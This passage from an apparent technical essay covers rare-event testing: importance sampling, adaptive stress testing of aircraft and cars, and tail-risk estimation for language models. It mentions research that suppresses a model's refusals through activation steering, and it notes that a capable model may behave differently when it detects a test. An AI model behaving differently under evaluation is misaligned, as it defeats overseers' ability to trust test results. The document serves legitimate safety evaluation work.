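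Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argue in *Artificial Collusion* that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria too slowly to matter to a firm. With mid-range settings, the algorithms in the 2020 simulations took about 850,000 periods to settle, which is 97 years if prices change once an hour.

Theory gives limited reassurance about off-path play, even with explicit states. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that Q-learners that remember a fixed number of past periods can learn subgame-perfect equilibria in which every deviation lowers the deviating player's payoff. The theorem assumes that the learners' value estimates start close enough to the equilibrium values. The equilibrium action then already has the highest estimated value after every history, including those that never occur, and the proof shows that learning is unlikely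 to change this. It doesn't show that learners with other initial estimates will find such an equilibrium.

Networks can also learn strategies that strict reasoning rules out. In another simulation, networks trained with PPO and DQN colluded when setting prices over a season with a fixed end. Collusion should be impossible there because nobody can punish a price cut in the last period. Both sellers should therefore cut prices in that period, and so also in the period before, and so on back to the start.

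### From definition to test

The refinements are nearly unusable for a large network if applied literally. Showing that a network plays a sequential equilibrium would require identifying its beliefs, finding a sequence of trembles that justifies them, and proving that its play is exactly optimal at every information set. The pricing algorithms almost never met even the weaker standard of subgame perfection, though they had only 225 states. Because nearly every learned policy fails such a standard, it can't distinguish a 1.8% loss from a disastrous one.

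The definitions are more useful as a guide to what to measure. If $Q(h,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ after history $h$ and following the policy from then on, the policy's shortfall at $h$ is

$$\max_a Q(h,a)-\sum_a\pi(a\mid h)\,Q(h,a).$$

Anyone with a simulator that can start from $h$ can estimate this shortfall without knowing how the network groups histories, and can override the network's choice at $h$ without retraining it. In the entry game, an incumbent that would fight 90% of the time has a shortfall of 1.8 after entry, however rarely entry occurs. The sum of gains from deviating would not reflect this shortfall, nor would exploitability in a comparable zero-sum game.

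When information is hidden, the result depends on beliefs. Suppose the incumbent can't see the size of the shop and still fights 90% of the time. Its shortfall is 1.8 if the shop is certainly large, 0.45 if both sizes are equally likely, and 0.1 if the shop is certainly small. The tester has to justify a belief or report the whole range.

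## Can behaviour in rare states be measured before deployment?

With a simulator that can start from any history, a tester can measure a policy's shortfall there, but still has to choose the histories and work out how much each one matters. All five views depend on evidence of this kind. For example, relying on extrapolation requires showing that the network can handle kinds of state that training left out, and relying on a fallback action requires knowing how often and where cars will stop. People disagree about whether tests can supply this evidence. Those who favour explicit requirements would prefer a proof, but formal verification works only for small networks and simple models, so without tests people would have to guess how most policies behave.

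I think testers can measure behaviour accurately, and often with few resources, in a rare state that they can describe and simulate. For failures nobody has found, current methods give rough estimates based on assumptions that are hard to check.

### Three million clean trials

The simplest test runs the policy many times under ordinary conditions and counts the failures. If the policy fails with probability $p$ per trial, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

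$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

To rule out a failure rate of one in a million, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure. A policy that fails once in ten million trials is ten times better than required, but it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in those three million trials. A test that allowed a single failure would need about 4.7 million trials.

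The bound holds only if the trials come from the same distribution as actual use. Three million trips in a dry summer do not bound the failure rate in floods. Strictly speaking, the tester also has to start the trials again whenever the developer retrains the policy.

### Frequency, failure rate and harm

Plain sampling mixes up quantities that a developer would want to know separately. If $d(s)$ is the probability that a trip meets state $s$, $f(s)$ the probability that the policy fails there, and $c(s)$ the harm that a failure does, the expected harm per trip is roughly

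$$\sum_s d(s)\,f(s)\,c(s).$$

Three million failure-free trials put an upper bound only on the sum of $d(s)f(s)$. They give no information about $c(s)$, and they can't distinguish a policy that always fails in a state that occurs on one trip in a million from one that fails once in 10,000 visits to a state that occurs on 1% of trips. If the rarer state becomes common, the first policy is far more dangerous than the second.

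Measuring $f(s)$ directly can take relatively few trials. If a flooded underpass occurs on one trip in 10,000 and a simulator can start from one, 300 trials there without a failure give an upper bound on $f$ of about 1%, and so bound this kind of failure at about one trip in a million. Plain sampling would need 10,000 times as many trials to reach the same bound, though the simulated trials cover only this one kind of state.

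Many tests measure $f$ without measuring $d$. The humanoid robots often fell after taking over from other agents, but in ordinary use they would hardly ever meet the states in which they took over. The same caution applies to tests with random actions or human starts. A trained adversary, by contrast, pushes $d$ as high as it can.

### Making rare events common

Importance sampling measures $d$ and $f$ together. The tester makes rare events common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of trial $x$ in normal use, $q(x)$ its probability in the altered simulator, and $F(x)$ equal to 1 if the policy fails and 0 otherwise. Then

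$$\Pr(\text{failure})=\mathbb E_{x\sim p}\big[F(x)\big]=\mathbb E_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,F(x)\right].$$

Suppose an underpass floods only when heavy rain coincides with a blocked drain. Each has a probability of 0.001 per trip, independently of the other, so the probability of a flood is one in a million per trip. The policy fails in half of all floods.

1. The tester raises both probabilities to 0.5, so a quarter of simulated trips meet a flood.
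2. Each flooded trip gets a weight of (0.001 × 0.001)/(0.5 × 0.5) = 4 × 10⁻⁶.
3. In 1,000 trips the policy fails about 125 times, which gives an estimate of 125 × 4 × 10⁻⁶/1,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁷.

This is the correct answer, with a standard error of about 8%. Plain sampling would need about 290 million trips to be as precise.

The method goes wrong if the tester overlooks a cause of failure. Suppose the policy also fails whenever a water main bursts, which happens on one trip in 100,000. If the tester leaves that probability unchanged, 1,000 trips have only a 1% chance of including a burst main. The estimate will almost certainly stay near 5 × 10⁻⁷, about 20 times too low, and its calculated standard error will still be about 8%.

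A program can search for inputs that make a language model fail. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, fed random text to small models with one, two or four layers and estimated how often a given token would be the model's top prediction. They used about 4.3 billion runs to find the true probabilities, which were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, but allowed each estimator only 65,536 runs. The best estimators were two forms of importance sampling that used the model's gradients to favour text likely to trigger the token.

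For the rarest tokens, however, these searches often found no triggering text and returned an estimate of zero, as Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Wu and Hilton had dealt with the zeros by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to whole answers from larger models. They first showed that testing one answer per question can miss harmful behaviour. On 313 harmful questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% when it always chose the most likely next token. Across 10,000 sampled answers per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. To estimate the rate for each question with fewer samples, they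 altered the model's internal activations to make refusals less likely, sampled from the altered model, and reweighted the answers. The resulting estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Another approach leaves the model unchanged. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause generation at intervals, copy the partial answers that seem to be heading towards the rare event, and drop some of the others. Each answer has a weight, which is split equally among its copies, so four copies of an answer with a weight of 0.01 get 0.0025 each. The estimate is correct on average however the method chooses what to copy, but a poor choice makes it noisy. In one test, an event had a probability of about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, and the best settings gave average estimates of 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ over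 40 runs. However, the standard deviation of a single run was about 2 × 10⁻⁵, and the method was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling.

A more useful advantage may be that testers can reuse the samples if they later widen the definition of harm. Liu and colleagues widened it enough to make the event about seven times as common, and their best estimates were still within about 2%. Estimates from two methods that concentrate on the original event, including Angell and colleagues' method, were about 60% too low.

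### Searching for the likeliest failure

An engineer who wants to fix a policy needs to see how it fails, and a failure rate doesn't show that. *Adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning to find the most probable way for a system to fail in a simulator. The learner controls the chance events, such as gusts of wind, pedestrians' movements and sensor noise. If $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$ and $s_t$ the state, the learner's total reward is

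$$\sum_t\log p(x_t\mid s_t)+\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the system fails,}\\ -\,m & \text{if it doesn't.}\end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus, which may be zero, and $m$ is the distance by which the system avoided a failure. Including $m$ guides the search towards near misses. The log probabilities add up to the log probability of the whole sequence, so among failing runs, the one with the highest reward is the most likely. By contrast, an ordinary trained adversary gets no penalty for relying on improbable events.

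In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used this method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They searched 100 two-aircraft encounters and found near mid-air collisions in 18, meaning the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In one of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to the first instruction, so the pilot was climbing from below the other aircraft.

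The 18% isn't a failure rate, because the search chose the disturbances and the encounters began in positions likely to lead to trouble. With a later version of the system, near collisions occurred in 0.017% of about six million ordinary simulated encounters. The search found no near collision in the other 82 encounters, either because none was possible or because it missed one. Lee and colleagues also describe a variant of the search that looks for cases where a new version of a system fails and the old version would not have, which would suit a developer who has just retrained a policy.

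Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, searched for collisions between a simple rule-based car and pedestrians at a crossing. They found collisions in all three scenarios, but in two of them the pedestrian was to blame. The third exposed a real flaw in the car, which ignored pedestrians until they stepped off the kerb. They suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, although this requires a formal definition of blame.

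The reward can also misdirect the search. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, note that a learner rewarded for likely events may settle on them and never find a failure. Their alternative algorithm found failures without being guided by the distance between car and pedestrian. The usual reward also treats all failures alike, whereas *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) uses one that accounts for severity as well as likelihood.

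The probability of the most likely failure can be far lower than the total probability of failure. If one path to a crash has a probability of 10⁻⁹ and a million other paths have 10⁻¹⁰ each, a search for the most likely failure should return the first path, but the total probability of a crash is about 10⁻⁴.

### Estimating a failure that nobody has found

Both importance sampling and stress testing need at least one run that fails. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that developers should also learn to estimate the probability of failures too rare for any search to find, and proposes doing this by analysing the network itself. Suppose a disaster requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If they are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is $0.01^{20}=10^{-40}$, which is too small to measure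 by sampling.

The weak point is the assumption that the features are independent. If the same inputs activate all 20 features, the true probability is 1%. The Alignment Research Center describes a network that computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input, computes it again in the next layer, and checks whether the two answers match, which they always do. An estimator that models one layer at a time may miss the connection, treat the answers as two separate coin tosses, and put the chance of a match at 50%.

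One of Wu and Hilton's methods makes a similar assumption. It records the network's activations in $n$ runs, splits each set into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This gives $n^2$ artificial samples, or about 4.3 billion from 65,536 runs. But uncorrelated parts may still depend on each other, and Parulekar and Liu found that the method overestimates probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. Their own method, which moves through the space of activations towards the rare event in stages, was generally more accurate when over- and underestimates were penalised about equally. The older method did better when underestimates were penalised much more, because most of its errors were overestimates.

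In 2024, neither the Alignment Research Center nor Wu and Hilton could beat importance sampling this way. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that beats plain sampling in a simple case. The method starts from a known distribution of inputs and approximates the means, covariances and higher-order statistics of the activations layer by layer. On networks with 256 units per layer, it used about as much computation as 5,695 samples and estimated probabilities of about two in a million with a relative error under 30%. With the same computation, plain sampling estimates such probabilities less accurately than always guessing zero.

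These networks had random weights, though. Training creates structure that breaks independence assumptions, and extending the method to trained networks is still an open problem. If someone solves it, developers could train a network to lower the estimate directly, which would provide a gradient for failures that never occur during training.

### Forecasting from a smaller sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead extrapolate from near misses. Even if a model refuses every dangerous request in a test, some requests come closer to succeeding than others. For each request, they estimate the probability of a harmful answer, then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that one request in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory suggests that, for large $n$,

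$$-\log Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-k},$$

with constants $C$ and $k$ that the tester fits to the ten riskiest requests. For example, if $Q$ is 0.0001 for 100 requests and 0.01 for 1,000, then $-\log Q$ halves with each tenfold increase. The forecast is 0.1 for 10,000 requests and 0.32 for 100,000.

Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of their misuse tests. Across all sample sizes, the forecasts were that close 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests was too low 72% of the time.

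The risk from the single most dangerous request differs from the chance of getting at least one harmful answer across all requests. If each of a million requests independently has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, no single request looks dangerous, but the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

The forecasts assume that requests after deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. That is a strong assumption, since Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A forecast also needs a trend to extrapolate. If a policy fails only at dead traffic signals and the test includes none, there are no near misses from which to estimate that trend.

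### Whether the test resembles the world

Errors in a simulator's assumptions cause errors in the failure rates estimated from it. If heavy rain is really ten times as common as the simulator assumes, the importance-sampling estimate for floods is ten times too low. In Koren and colleagues' tests, pedestrians changed speed and direction at random without regard to the car, so the "most likely" collision was the most likely one only for pedestrians who ignore cars. Lee and colleagues assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay, so their search could not have found failures that depend on a real pilot hesitating or disobeying. Developers can check individual failures on a test track, but they can't confirm there how often those failures will occur. A capable model may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test, so good test results may not hold after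 deployment.

Nobody knows the exact distribution of states a policy will meet in deployment, and it can change after the test. The Alignment Research Center suggests testing on a broader distribution, for instance by adding noise to the training inputs, but this may mostly find failures on inputs that will never occur.

Keeping $d$ and $f$ separate helps when testers can anticipate a change in conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one trip in 10,000 meets a dead traffic signal and that the car blocks the junction at 2% of them. The overall failure rate is two in a million trips. In a blackout, a trip might meet ten dead signals, and the chance of blocking at least one junction would be $1-0.98^{10}$, or about 18%. A tester who recorded only the overall rate couldn't calculate this. Even 18% would be too low if the 2% came from testing one car at a time, because cars wait longer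 for help when the whole fleet needs it at once.
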